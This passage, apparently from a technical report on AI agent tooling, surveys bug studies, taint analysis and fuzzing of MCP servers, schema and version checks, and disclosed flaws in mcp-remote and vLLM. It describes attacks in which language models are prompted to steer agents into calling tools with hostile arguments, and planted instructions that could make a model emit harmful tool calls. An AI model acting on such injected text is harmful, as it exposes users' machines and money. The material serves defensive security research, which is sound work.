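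In another 62 bugs, the model called a real tool with an argument that was malformed or that the orchestrator mishandled. In Gemini CLI, for example, a model wrote a note describing a code change and put some words in backticks. The note was valid text, but the orchestrator passed it through a shell, which treats text in backticks as a command, and those words disappeared from the note. This is a parser differential between the shell and the program that was meant to store the note.

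Developers fixed 62 of the 255 bugs by changing the orchestrator's code, and 40 of those fixes dealt with format conflicts or tool arguments. They often added a check on arguments before the tool runs, or made a parser more tolerant. For example, a LangChain parser expected "YES" or "NO", and developers changed it to also accept "Not relevant (NO)". That change is sensible for this reply, but each such exception could also cause the parser to misread a different reply.

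The fault in `parse_price` would not appear in these figures, because it misreads C's price whatever the model writes. Chen and colleagues excluded 2,782 issues that did not depend on a particular model reply, and they don't report how many concerned tool responses. A few of the 255 bugs involve tool responses. In one CrewAI case, a user asked for a single database record, the agent retrieved ten thousand, and the next request to the model exceeded its length limit.

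### Bugs that developers ask about and repair

In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) examined 4,341 posts and code snippets from GitHub, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and the forums of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They kept 1,268 that described a bug in enough detail. On GitHub, they took closed issues and code changes marked as fixes from projects that use agent frameworks, and left out the frameworks' own code. They determined each bug's cause from its fix, an answer the asker had accepted, or their own check of a proposed solution.

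| Label | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Type: parsing bug | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Cause: outside data reached the model in the wrong format | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Cause: the model's output had the wrong format | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Effect: crash | 60.6% | 47.0% |
| Effect: incorrect output | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Effect: failed task with no record of the failure | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Effect: unknown | 6.6% | 27.0% |

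The parsing label covers only failures to parse the model's output, which seem almost negligible here. `parse_price` parses a supplier's text, so its fault would probably count as a logic bug, the largest type on both sites (22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub). The row about outside data is the closest match to the purchase, but it probably wouldn't cover the price of 1.25 either, since that value has the type and format the model expects.

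*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) focuses on MCP servers. The researchers found 13,555 projects that use MCP's Python library and kept 279 after excluding unpopular projects, tutorials and projects not described in English. A language model then picked out the bug reports from these projects' closed issues. It had agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in a trial on 40 issues, so the selection must contain some errors. Removing reports that developers had closed as outdated, duplicate or impossible to reproduce left 3,282. The researchers grouped these by topic and read the 407 about MCP itself.

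They gave 419 labels to the issues whose cause they could establish. Of these, 133 concerned the connection between a server and its tools, 120 the connection between server and host, and 115 the server's own setup. The remaining labels went to documentation (29) and ordinary programming errors (22). A narrow count of parsing and data formats gives 30 labels, or 7%:

- 14 for arguments that did not match the declared schema or type,
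- 7 for other mismatches between a tool's interface and the way it parsed its arguments,
- 7 for responses in an incompatible format,
- 2 for malformed configuration files.

Logging also caused parsing errors. It accounts for 16 labels, some of them for servers that wrote log messages to the channel reserved for JSON. The host tried to parse these as protocol messages and failed.

Only 18 labels, or 4%, concerned the handling of tool responses. Seven were for overlong responses, seven for the incompatible formats just mentioned, three for poor error reports and one for unsafe handling of text in prompts. Three more labels, filed under API configuration, concerned responses from external APIs.

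These 18 labels don't show the share of response faults among all bugs in the 279 projects. A report about a misread price would probably be in one of the topics that Taraghi and colleagues named from a sample of reports but did not label issue by issue. Those topics include 310 reports on databases and data handling, 66 on data types and schemas, and 60 on file formats and character encodings. Checking them for silent wrong values would take little work and provide better evidence.

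The researchers also asked people who build MCP software which of 29 types of fault they had met. Response handling was the most common, reported by 67% of respondents, although it made up only 4% of the labels. This suggests that it is underreported in public issues. However, the researchers collected 10,756 email addresses and got only 41 valid responses, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The question also didn't distinguish between people who had met the fault once and people who meet it every week.

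### Why silent errors go unreported

People can only report faults they notice. If `parse_price` crashed on "1.250,00", the company would have an error message to search for and a line number to give the developers. Because it returns 1.25 instead, the company sees only a payment of 1,250 euros to an approved supplier, which it may never compare with A's offer. Even if a bookkeeper notices the problem, the company may blame the model for choosing badly and never check the helper.

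The way researchers select reports makes the gap larger. Requiring several comments favours faults that many people recognise as the same fault. Excluding reports that developers could not reproduce removes some errors that depend on one supplier's data on one day. Private code, which usually includes a company's own price parser, is missing altogether.

The ratio of crashes to wrong outputs in the reports equals the true ratio multiplied by how many times more likely people are to report a crash than a wrong output. In the Stack Overflow sample, crashes outnumber wrong outputs by 3.7 to 1. If developers were 3.7 times as likely to ask about a crash as about a wrong output, the two would actually be equally common. None of these three studies measured the reporting rates, so the true ratio could be well above or well below one.

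Silent errors outnumber crashes by 108 to 71 in the sample of agent-reactive bugs, but crashes are far more common on Stack Overflow. The main reason is probably that many people who post on Stack Overflow are still trying to get their program to run, whereas Codex users have a finished product. Only 2 of the 82 agent-reactive bugs in Codex were crashes. The Codex figures are the better guide for an agent that already works well enough to pay invoices.

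### Tracing arguments to dangerous operations

Searching the code itself avoids the reporting problem. The most common technique in this field is taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted input can reach a sensitive operation in a program. The place where the input enters is called the source, and the sensitive operation is called the sink. Suppose the purchasing company adds a tool that stores invoices under a name the agent chooses:

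`path = "invoices/" + filename`

`write_file(path, text)`

The source is the argument `filename`. Its content flows into `path`, which reaches the sink `write_file`. The program never checks that the path stays inside the invoices folder, so a file name that leads up to a parent folder could overwrite a file outside it. To fix this fault, called path traversal, the developer works out the full path and rejects it if it lies outside the folder. Such a check is called a sanitizer, and an analyser reports a flow from source to sink only if it finds no sanitizer between them.

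*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines taint analysis with an actual attack. The analysis treats every argument of an MCP tool as a source. Its sinks are functions that run shell commands, contact web addresses or access files. These correspond respectively to command injection, in which part of an argument runs as a command; server-side request forgery, in which a caller makes the server contact an address that should be off limits; and path traversal.

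A taint analyser may report only a file and a line, but an attacker has to know which tool to target. VIPER-MCP therefore finds the smallest function that encloses the reported line and identifies the tool it belongs to. A language model then writes requests that might lead an agent to call this tool with a harmful argument. VIPER-MCP sends each request to a real agent and records whether the argument reaches the sink. If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the request to correct that. If the agent chose the right tool but the argument did not reach the sink, VIPER-MCP changes the argument. The next round starts from the requests that got furthest.

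Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 open-source repositories of MCP servers and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, recording an attack from the request to the sink for each. So far, 67 have received a public vulnerability identifier. This is strong evidence that the 106 faults are real, but weaker evidence of how many remain, since the search covered three kinds of fault and counted only those that their system managed to exploit through an agent.

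When another group ran VIPER-MCP on 273 servers, the taint analysis flagged 48, and in the second stage the agent confirmed an exploit in 11 of those. Direct testing found a fault on one server where the agent had confirmed nothing because it had called the suspicious tool with a harmless public web address.

Taint analysis would not find the error in `parse_price`. C's text is untrusted and could serve as a source, but it flows only into a number that the tool returns. If an analyst declared the returned value a sink, the analyser would flag every tool that passes on outside data, and most tools are meant to do that. An analyser might even reasonably classify `parse_price` as a sanitizer, because a number cannot contain a command or a file path. The number also passes through the model before it affects the payment, and the analyser has no code to follow there.

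### Tools that misbehave and return normally

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it misbehave. It needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output is right or wrong. The traditional oracle is whether the program crashes, and the fuzzer saves any input that causes a crash. This works badly for tools because they can misbehave without crashing. When the invoice tool overwrites a file outside its folder, it returns "saved", just as it does after a correct write.

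Finding such faults with a fuzzer requires knowing what the tool is supposed to refuse. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) gets this information from the tool's description, which the developer has already written for the model. A schema describes both a web address and a file name as text, but the description usually shows which one an argument is.

ToFu has a library of 74 checks. A typical check specifies which arguments it applies to, which hostile inputs to try, which rule the tool should follow, and what to observe while the tool runs. For example, the path traversal check applies to arguments that look like file paths. It supplies paths that lead out of the permitted folder and requires every file the tool opens to be inside that folder.

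A language model reads each tool's description and selects the relevant checks, three on average. It also decides whether the tool should reject each kind of hostile input, return a harmless value such as an empty list, or accept the input because that is the tool's purpose. The model then adapts sample inputs to the tool's schema. An ordinary fuzzer varies these inputs for 60 seconds per tool, without further use of the model.

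ToFu detects violations in two ways. In Python programs it records sensitive operations, so it can see which file a tool really opened. For other programs it relies mainly on the tool's answer. If *V*(*x*) means that input *x* breaks the rule, and *T*(*x*) is the tool's answer, ToFu reports a fault when

*V*(*x*) and not Reject(*T*(*x*)),

that is, when the tool accepts something it should have refused. One tool took an argument described as the address of a "webpage" to photograph. Its code checked only that the argument was a valid address. ToFu supplied the address of a file on the server's own disk, and the tool returned a picture of the file's contents. Only the word "webpage" in the description made this a fault.

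A tool's description matters less when the tool is meant to be dangerous. ToFu ran a script-execution tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running the caller's script is the tool's documented purpose. VIPER-MCP's automatic judge had counted the same behaviour as an exploit, one of many disagreements between such systems.

Ananto and colleagues took their servers from an existing collection of 13,875 records. They removed duplicates and kept only Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars. That left 1,404 projects with at least one tool. They could install and start 482 of these, and in 273 at least one tool completed a call successfully.

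ToFu reported 508 candidate faults. The researchers reproduced them by hand and read the code to see what the developer intended. They rejected 103 candidates and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 343 tools on 118 servers. Tools outnumber bugs because several tools can share the same faulty code.

| Fault | Bugs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool repeats dangerous characters from its input without escaping them |
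| Path traversal | 64 | The tool accesses files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Line breaks in an argument let a caller forge entries in the log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool contacts addresses it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data it should keep private |
| Command injection | 3 | Part of an argument runs as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file it created |

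43% of the servers had a verified bug, but many of these bugs are mild. Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the total. Reflected output lets an attacker run a script if a web browser displays the result, but does much less harm if nothing interprets it. In an agent, it could also carry the forged fields described earlier, and escaping does not reliably stop them.

ToFu found bugs in 343 of the 273 servers' 3,405 tools, or about 10%. But a full run executed only about 1,500 tools, because many others needed a password or a service that was missing. The share among the tools that ran could therefore be over 20%. It can't be calculated exactly because the 343 tools come from several runs combined, which may have reached somewhat different tools.

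ToFu found 74 bugs of the three kinds that VIPER-MCP covers, or 27 per 100 servers. VIPER-MCP found 106 vulnerabilities, or 0.27 per 100 repositories, about a hundredth of ToFu's rate. Part of the difference comes from the samples, since ToFu's contains only fairly popular servers that run. The rest probably comes from the standard of proof. ToFu passes hostile arguments straight to a tool, while VIPER-MCP has to get an agent to supply them. A company can't use either rate to estimate how likely its own server is to be vulnerable.

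ToFu's approach is justified if attackers can choose a tool's arguments. Ananto and colleagues show one way to do this. They asked a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call, and the orchestrator ran it as a call. They reproduced this in six frameworks. Their detailed example used a small model and two dummy tools, so it shows that parsing replies offers no protection by itself, but it does not show how often larger models would comply.

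Fuzzing can also do damage. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed other programs' terminal sessions, and a third started processes without limit. The researchers had put every fuzzer in a sandbox, and anyone repeating the tests should do the same.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Most of ToFu's path traversal bugs are also mismatches between a description and the code behind it. The developer states that a tool stays within its workspace, but the code lets it reach files outside. Ananto and colleagues mention that a developer may create a mismatch deliberately, either by exaggerating what a tool can do so that models choose it more often or by hiding a malicious function behind a harmless description. Mismatches also result from carelessness.

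Sun and colleagues point out that MCP sets the format of a tool call but does not enforce a match between a tool's description and its behavior.

ToFu's experiments show how much a tool's description helps in finding faults. When the researchers stopped the language model from selecting checks and ran only the 11 that apply to every tool, path traversal candidates fell from about 100 to none. When they instead applied all 74 checks to every tool, the number of reports more than doubled, and more than 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. One tool may be designed to accept a file path that another must refuse, and often only the description records this difference.

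ToFu can also produce wrong results when a tool's description is wrong. If a developer writes that a tool may read any file on the disk, ToFu will treat that behaviour as correct. A person still has to decide whether the documented behaviour is acceptable.

The purchasing agent needs its tools' results to match their descriptions. Suppose `get_quote` has the description "Returns the supplier's total price in euros", but the helper returns 950 for the goods and overlooks 300 for freight. The result doesn't match the description, even though the supplier's name is a normal input, the call succeeds, and 950 is a valid number. ToFu's checks cover dangerous inputs, side effects, crashes and secrets in the output, but none of them compares a returned price with the real one.

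### How much evidence concerns responses

The five studies contain very little about false values that come back from a tool.

| Study | Data covered | Findings on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Model's replies to the orchestrator | A few cases, with no separate count |
| Islam and colleagues | All kinds | 1.3% of labels on Stack Overflow and 0.5% on GitHub |
| Taraghi and colleagues | All kinds | 18 of 419 labels, plus 3 on responses from outside APIs |
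| Sun and colleagues | Arguments to tools | None |
| Ananto and colleagues | Arguments to tools | 115 tools' or servers' bugs in which output repeats the caller's own input |

Even the 18 labels mostly describe faults that someone would notice. A response that is too long stalls the agent, and a missing field usually causes a parsing or validation error. Five other labels in the same taxonomy come closest to describing a false result. They cover tools that ignored a parameter, or whose operations were logged as successful but did not have the intended effect. An agent that reads "payment cancelled" when nothing has been cancelled is in much the same position as one that reads 1.25.

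Some evidence comes from ToolFuzz, which Ananto and colleagues ran for comparison. It has a language model write requests based on a tool's documentation, lets an agent carry them out, and has another model judge whether the answers are correct. On the 273 servers, it reported incorrect answers from 114 tools. Nobody checked these reports by hand, and ToolFuzz's developers found that 46% of such reports were false. If that rate applied here, about 60 of the 114 would be real. But an answer can also be wrong because the documentation led the agent to misuse a working tool, so the number of tools that returned a false value could be much lower.

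The selection of servers adds to the shortage, because ToFu could test only tools that work without an account or a paid service, and tools that wrap an outside API often need one. On a server for a content management system, ToFu executed all 123 tools, but only one call succeeded because the rest failed at the login. On a server for Google's office programs, only one tool succeeded. Automatic testing therefore covers tools that rely heavily on outside responses less well than it covers other tools.

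Testing one tool at a time has a similar limit. A fault in `get_quote` costs money only when the agent then calls `pay_invoice`. Ananto and colleagues acknowledge that some faults need a sequence of calls, for example when one tool creates a resource and another deletes it, and leave these to future work. They cite *Les Dissonances* (2026), which examines how one tool's output can contaminate another tool's arguments. That work is about attacks, though, and a correct price in continental notation is not an attack. They also cite *Exposed by Design* (2026), which measures what MCP servers on the public internet expose by default. Exposure determines who can send arguments to a tool, but a server that only its owner can reach may still return a wrong price.

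Response faults may be more common than these studies show. The studies that search code were not designed to find them, and the studies of bug reports depend on somebody noticing them. Response handling ranked high in the survey, which suggests a larger problem, but 41 people are too few to establish its size.

A direct test is possible, because a tester who controls the outside data knows the right answer. For a price parser, the fuzzer can pick a price *p*, write it in some notation *n*, and require that

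`parse_price(write(p, n))` returns *p* or an error.

With *p* = 1,250 and continental notation, `parse_price` returns 1.25 and fails at once. To test all of `get_quote`, the company can replace the supplier's API with a program that sends quotes with known totals. It would then also not need an account with each supplier. If a quote lists 950 for the goods and 300 for freight, a tool that returns 950 is wrong, but the test can detect this only if the person who wrote it thought of charging freight separately.

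## API contracts, and tools that change after review

Testing `get_quote` with known totals shows only how the tool behaves at the time of the test. A supplier can later change its API, and the tool's maintainer can release new code. The company therefore has to check each response as it arrives and detect when a tool's behavior has changed since the review. A schema helps with checking responses, but it covers only part of the API contract.

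### What a schema can check

Suppose the company stops maintaining its own `get_quote` and uses one that an outside firm runs on an MCP server. The firm declares this output schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": { "enum": ["A", "B", "C"] },
    "total": { "type": "number", "minimum": 100, "maximum": 1500 },
    "currency": { "const": "EUR" },
    "quoted_at": { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
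    "invoice": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "total", "currency", "quoted_at", "invoice"]
}
```

Here `enum` lists the permitted values and `const` permits only one. The following response satisfies the schema:

```json
{
  "supplier": "C",
  "total": 940,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "quoted_at": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
  "invoice": "C-1187"
}
```

C's invoice is for 1,250 euros, so the company loses 270 euros again.

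| Question about the response | Evidence needed | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Is `total` a number? | The message | Yes |
| Are all required fields present? | The message | Yes |
| Is `total` between 100 and 1,500? | The message | Yes |
| Is the amount really in euros? | C's price list or terms of sale | Unknown |
| Is the price current? | The time at which C set it | Unknown |
| Does it agree with the invoice? | The invoice | No |
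| Is it all that C will charge? | C's final bill | No |

The schema can require the label "EUR", but the firm's code may write that label into every response, even when C quoted dollars. The company could also reject any quote more than a day old, but if the firm fills in `quoted_at` with the time of the request, a price from last spring would pass. Many validators would accept a malformed time such as "last Tuesday", because the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema does not enforce `format` by default.

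JSON Schema also has no keyword for arithmetic between fields. If a response listed goods, freight and a total, ordinary code would have to check that goods plus freight equals the total. Unless the schema forbids unknown fields, a newly added field for a freight charge passes validation without being checked.

### What MCP requires of servers and clients

The July 2026 revision of the specification from Model Context Protocol words the relevant rules as follows:

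| Subject | Wording of the specification |
|---|---|
| Servers | "Servers MUST provide structured results that conform to this schema." |
| Clients | "Clients SHOULD validate structured results against this schema." |
| Annotations | "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers" |

The company should treat the client's "SHOULD" as a "MUST" for any result that can lead to a payment.

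According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision also allows output schemas to use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword and structured results to be any JSON value. The firm could then write conditional rules, such as requiring a freight charge whenever C delivers the goods. It could also declare that `get_quote` returns a bare number, which would leave no field for the currency.

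Annotations are short statements about a tool's behaviour that a server attaches to the tool's definition. Apart from a display title, there are four, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. None covers units, freshness or accuracy.

If an untrusted server's annotation falsely marks a payment tool as safe to repeat, a client that believes it may retry after a garbled reply and pay the invoice twice. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. The reviewers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how far to trust a server. The post advises anyone who needs a guarantee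 to use network controls, sandboxing or another mechanism that enforces it. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for its TypeScript library, is stricter, saying that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

### An experiment on schemas for tool arguments

Schemas might also make models use tools more carefully. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested this in March 2026 with a small set of simulated software faults. An agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to find the cause of a fault by searching logs, reading settings and running tests.

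Sigdel and Baral described the tools to the model in prose in one group of runs and in JSON Schema in another. In a third group, they used the same schemas and also told the model exactly which field was wrong whenever it made an invalid call. They generated the prose and the schemas from the same source so that neither contained more information. They ran 8 tasks with three random seeds and excluded 12 runs that timed out, which left 276.

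| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the declared format | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by almost a third, while the number of valid but useless calls, which Sigdel and Baral call semantic misuse, more than tripled. The increase probably comes from how failures were counted, not from worse choices by the model. The four step limits average seven, and the three kinds of failure add up to 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, so the model wasted nearly every step either way. A malformed call can't also count as semantic misuse, so when schemas made more calls valid, the model's poor choices counted as semantic misuse instead.

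The model was a compressed, half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 running on a local machine, far smaller than the models companies use for agents. It solved no tasks in any condition, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work. A stronger model might make few format errors even with prose descriptions, or might use the steps that schemas save to solve tasks. Sigdel and Baral limit their claims accordingly. Their schemas described only the arguments of tools, so the experiment doesn't apply to wrong values in results.

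### How often servers change under the same name

A company that has reviewed the firm's server identifies it by name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examines how stable such names are, using the complete public MCP registry as of August 2026. The registry, where developers publish servers, held 21,643 servers in 72,606 versions.

Kraishan counted versions with the same registry name as one server. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, the census compared each version's description, packages to install, and remote addresses to contact with those of the next version.

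| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the meaning or the destination changes while every identifier stays the same, and found at least one silent change in 40.6% of these servers. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because in about nine in ten of those servers the description had been rewritten, and the comparison counts a corrected spelling mistake as a rewrite. The true shares may be higher, however, because the census compared only 37,160 of the 50,963 pairs of consecutive versions implied by the registry's totals.

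The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census can't show how often a tool changed under the same name. The census measures changes in what servers advertise. The firm could rewrite `get_quote` completely without altering any of the three fields.

The moves to another host matter most for security. A client that looks up the server's address after such a move sends its requests, and perhaps its passwords, to a different machine without any notice from MCP. A client that saved the old address keeps using the old machine, which somebody else may control by then. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine and doesn't claim that any were malicious, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover.

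Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for weaknesses. Among those with several versions, servers with a silent change had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Most of these findings were for servers that accept network connections without a login. This doesn't show that the changes introduced the weaknesses. When Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real. The comparison also didn't adjust for code size, and Kraishan's separate analysis showed that larger servers had many more findings. Frequent changes to a listing are easy to detect and are a reason to look at a server more closely, but they are not evidence of a fault.

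*ProbeID* (2026) tested behaviour more directly by sending the same queries with the same arguments to tools on 16 MCP servers over at least 77 days. In all ten repeats from day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from their first ones. No server's reported version number changed during the study, so a company that checked only version numbers would have missed all seven cases. Some of these tools may have been correct both times, since a tool that reports live data is supposed to give different answers as the data changes.

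### Pinning versions and hashing definitions

Version pinning means installing one exact version of a package and refusing later ones until somebody has reviewed them. A careful team also stores a hash of the package file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever they change. Pinning works well for code that runs on the company's own machines. For example, the email package postmark-mcp turned malicious in a later release, and an exact pin would have kept its users on an earlier, harmless version.

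A pinned package can still install unpinned dependencies, so the team needs to pin those too. Kraishan estimates that 2.75% of the scanned servers had such a dependency. Pinning also delays security fixes, and it has no effect on the supplier's API.

A company that uses a remote server has no code to pin. The firm operating the server can change the code at any time, and the server reports its own version number. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that nobody verifies these numbers and that software "SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions".

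The company can still store a hash of each tool's definition, meaning its name, description, schemas and annotations. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) argues that clients must do this and ask for the user's consent again if a server returns a different definition under the same name. Under the protocol, users currently consent to a tool's name, so a server can keep the name and change the rest of the definition. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats, found that MCP clients did not alert users to such changes.

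Servers can announce changes to their tools, but the company shouldn't depend on that, because MCP only recommends that they notify clients, and only clients that have subscribed. A client may also keep a copy of the tool list for a period the server suggests. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this period a "freshness hint, not a guarantee", so a tool's definition can change while the client is still using its copy.

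A few details determine how well a definition hash works:

- The client should put the JSON into a standard order first, because a server that merely swaps two fields would otherwise trigger an alarm.
- It should store the server's address along with the tool's name, since two servers may both offer a `get_quote`.
- Whoever records the hash should use the agent's own account, because a server may show different tools to different accounts.
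- The schema should be complete in itself. A JSON schema can refer to another one at a web address, and whoever controls that address could raise the maximum price without changing the hash. MCP forbids clients to fetch such references automatically unless someone has switched that on.

Even a perfect hash covers only the tool's definition, not the server's code or data. *MCP-38* lists new code and compromised dependencies behind an unchanged interface among its examples. If the firm installs a version of `parse_price` that turns "1.250,00" into 1,125, the definition, the hash and the version number can all stay the same. Hash checks also miss problems that were already in the definition when the user approved it. A description containing characters that the approval screen doesn't display will pass every later check as long as it doesn't change.

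### Comparing schemas and testing contracts

A hash changes whether someone corrects a typo or adds a new currency. Comparing the old and new schemas can distinguish these changes. For results, the new schema is safe if it permits only what the old one permitted, because the company's software can then handle every response. If the firm starts to allow "USD" as well as "EUR", the comparison should fail. For arguments, the new schema must instead accept everything the agent was allowed to send before.

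Schema comparison can't detect a change in what a field means. If `total` used to include freight and now excludes it, both schemas still describe a number between 100 and 1,500. Schemas with conditional rules, which the July revision permits, are also harder to compare, so a team may have to have a person review them.

In a consumer-driven contract test, the company that uses an interface writes example requests and lists the parts of each response that it relies on. The provider runs these examples before every release. One example could be a quote with 950 euros for goods and 300 for freight, for which the company requires a total of 1,250. This test would catch a total that left out freight before any customer received a wrong price.

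The method works best when both sides belong to the same organisation or have a contract that obliges the provider to run the tests. A provider with thousands of customers may refuse to run them, and a dishonest one can report success without doing so. The tests also usually run on prepared data, so they can pass while the live system returns stale prices. Many teams check only that fields exist and have the right type, which adds little to a schema, so the examples need to specify actual values.

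A formal policy announced in July gives developers at least twelve months before a deprecated feature is removed from the Model Context Protocol. The policy covers only the protocol's own features, so a firm can still change its tool overnight.

### Queries with known answers

The company can test the live tool without the firm's cooperation if it knows what some of the results should be. It could ask C to keep a test item in its catalogue at 950 euros plus 300 for freight, and then call `get_quote` for that item every day. Any result other than 1,250 means something between C's database and the company has changed. This is the only method here that tests the server's code, its data and C's API together.

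A test covers only the cases that someone chose to include. If a fault affects one product in a hundred, fifty randomly chosen test items would miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and the company would need roughly 300 items to find it 95% of the time. Choosing items by notation, currency and type of charge is much more efficient, because the code is likely to behave differently when these change.

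A query with a known answer can also raise a false alarm. In *ProbeID*, a directory-listing tool gave a different answer because somebody had changed the computer used for the measurements. *ProbeID* excluded this tool and two others affected by the study's own test software, but an automatic check might have blocked all three.

The same study tested a gate that compares a tool's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour before the agent uses it. On 16 benchmark tasks in which a server changed for the worse after approval, the gate reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. Even one corrupted result can still lead an agent to pay the wrong supplier.

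The table shows which methods would detect a change to the firm's remote server. "If covered" means that the method would detect the change only if someone had chosen a suitable example.

| Change after review | Definition hash | Schema comparison | Contract test | Known-answer query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schema now permits dollars | Yes | Yes | If covered | If covered |
| `total` now excludes freight, and only the description mentions it | Yes | No | If covered | If covered |
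| New code misreads "1.250,00" | No | No | If covered | If covered |
| The server answers test items correctly and falsifies the rest | No | No | No | No |
| C quotes 940 and invoices 1,250 for real orders | No | No | No | No |

The company can make test items harder to recognise by varying them and sending them through the same account as real requests. It still has to compare each quote with its invoice to catch the dishonest quote. A successful live test of `pay_invoice` would move money, so the company needs a test account from the bank.

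More frequent checks limit the damage a changed tool can do. If the company sends its test queries once a day and the agent buys four times a day, up to four purchases can rely on a changed tool before anyone notices. Sending a test query before each payment shortens the time between check and purchase to a few seconds and adds one call per payment. If the answer is wrong, the orchestrator should block `pay_invoice` and leave `get_quote` available, so that an employee can see what changed while the agent can't spend money.

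## Disclosed vulnerabilities and attacks, case by case

The six cases here concern software that people used, unlike the purchase that cost the company 270 euros, which is an invented example. The same questions apply to each: which untrusted input reached the code, what the code did with it, how the developers fixed the fault, and whether tighter permissions or a review would have prevented it. Tighter permissions could have prevented or limited the damage in every case, but they could not have corrected the false currency price in the last one.

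### A login address that ran as a command

Many hosts could at first connect only to MCP servers on the same computer. The program mcp-remote gets around this by running locally and passing messages on to a remote server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a fault in it, CVE-2025-6514, that let a remote server run programs on the user's machine. (RCE stands for remote code execution, and a CVE number is a public identifier for a vulnerability.)

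When a server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page. mcp-remote checked that the address was valid, but accepted any kind of address, and passed it to a helper package that opens web pages. On Windows, the helper did so through PowerShell, a shell (a program that runs typed commands). PowerShell treats some characters that are legal in an address as the start of a command, so a hostile server could send an address that ran arbitrary commands. On macOS and Linux, the helper did not use a shell, and an attacker could start programs but had little control over their arguments.

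The user first had to connect either to a hostile server or to a legitimate one over an unencrypted connection, where somebody on the local network could alter the traffic.

The maintainer fixed the fault in version 0.1.16. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires clients to accept only web addresses for logins and forbids them to open addresses through a shell. Clients need both rules. JFrog's researchers started a program from inside an ordinary-looking web address, which the first rule alone might allow. On macOS and Linux, an address that pointed to a local file could start a program without a shell, so forbidding the shell would not have been enough to protect those systems.

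mcp-remote has to open a web page, but it doesn't have to start arbitrary programs. Permission to open only web pages would have prevented the attack, and a hostile server could at worst have shown the user a misleading page. A review would have found the fault only if it included the helper package, because mcp-remote's own code contains only a harmless-looking call to open an address.

### A parser that ran the model's reply

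Companies use vLLM to run language models on their own servers. It also parses the models' tool calls, which is part of an orchestrator's job. In August 2025, the vLLM project disclosed that its parser for the Qwen3-Coder model could execute the model's output as code (CVE-2025-9141; vLLM, 2025).

The parser converted each argument from text into a number, a list or another type. If it didn't recognise the argument's declared type, it passed the text to Python's `eval`, which runs text as a Python expression. This works for a list of numbers, but `eval` also runs any function call in the text. Anyone with an account on the server could run code there by getting the model to write that code as an argument.

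The fault affected only servers whose operators had enabled tool calling and chosen this parser, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, the parser was added to vLLM in July 2025, so the fault existed for only about a month before version 0.10.1.1 fixed it.

Red Hat rates CVE-2025-9141 "important" rather than "critical" because an attacker needs a login. The login requirement is less reassuring for an agent that reads web pages or email, since an instruction planted there could in principle make the model write the harmful argument during an honest user's session.

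The parser should have handled unrecognised types most strictly, because it had the least information about how to interpret their text. It could have left the argument as plain text or returned an error. A sandbox would have kept the attacker's code away from the rest of the machine, but the code would still have run inside the program that parses tool calls, where it might have changed other users' calls. A reviewer could have found this fault by searching the parser for `eval`.

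### Data that passed for an object

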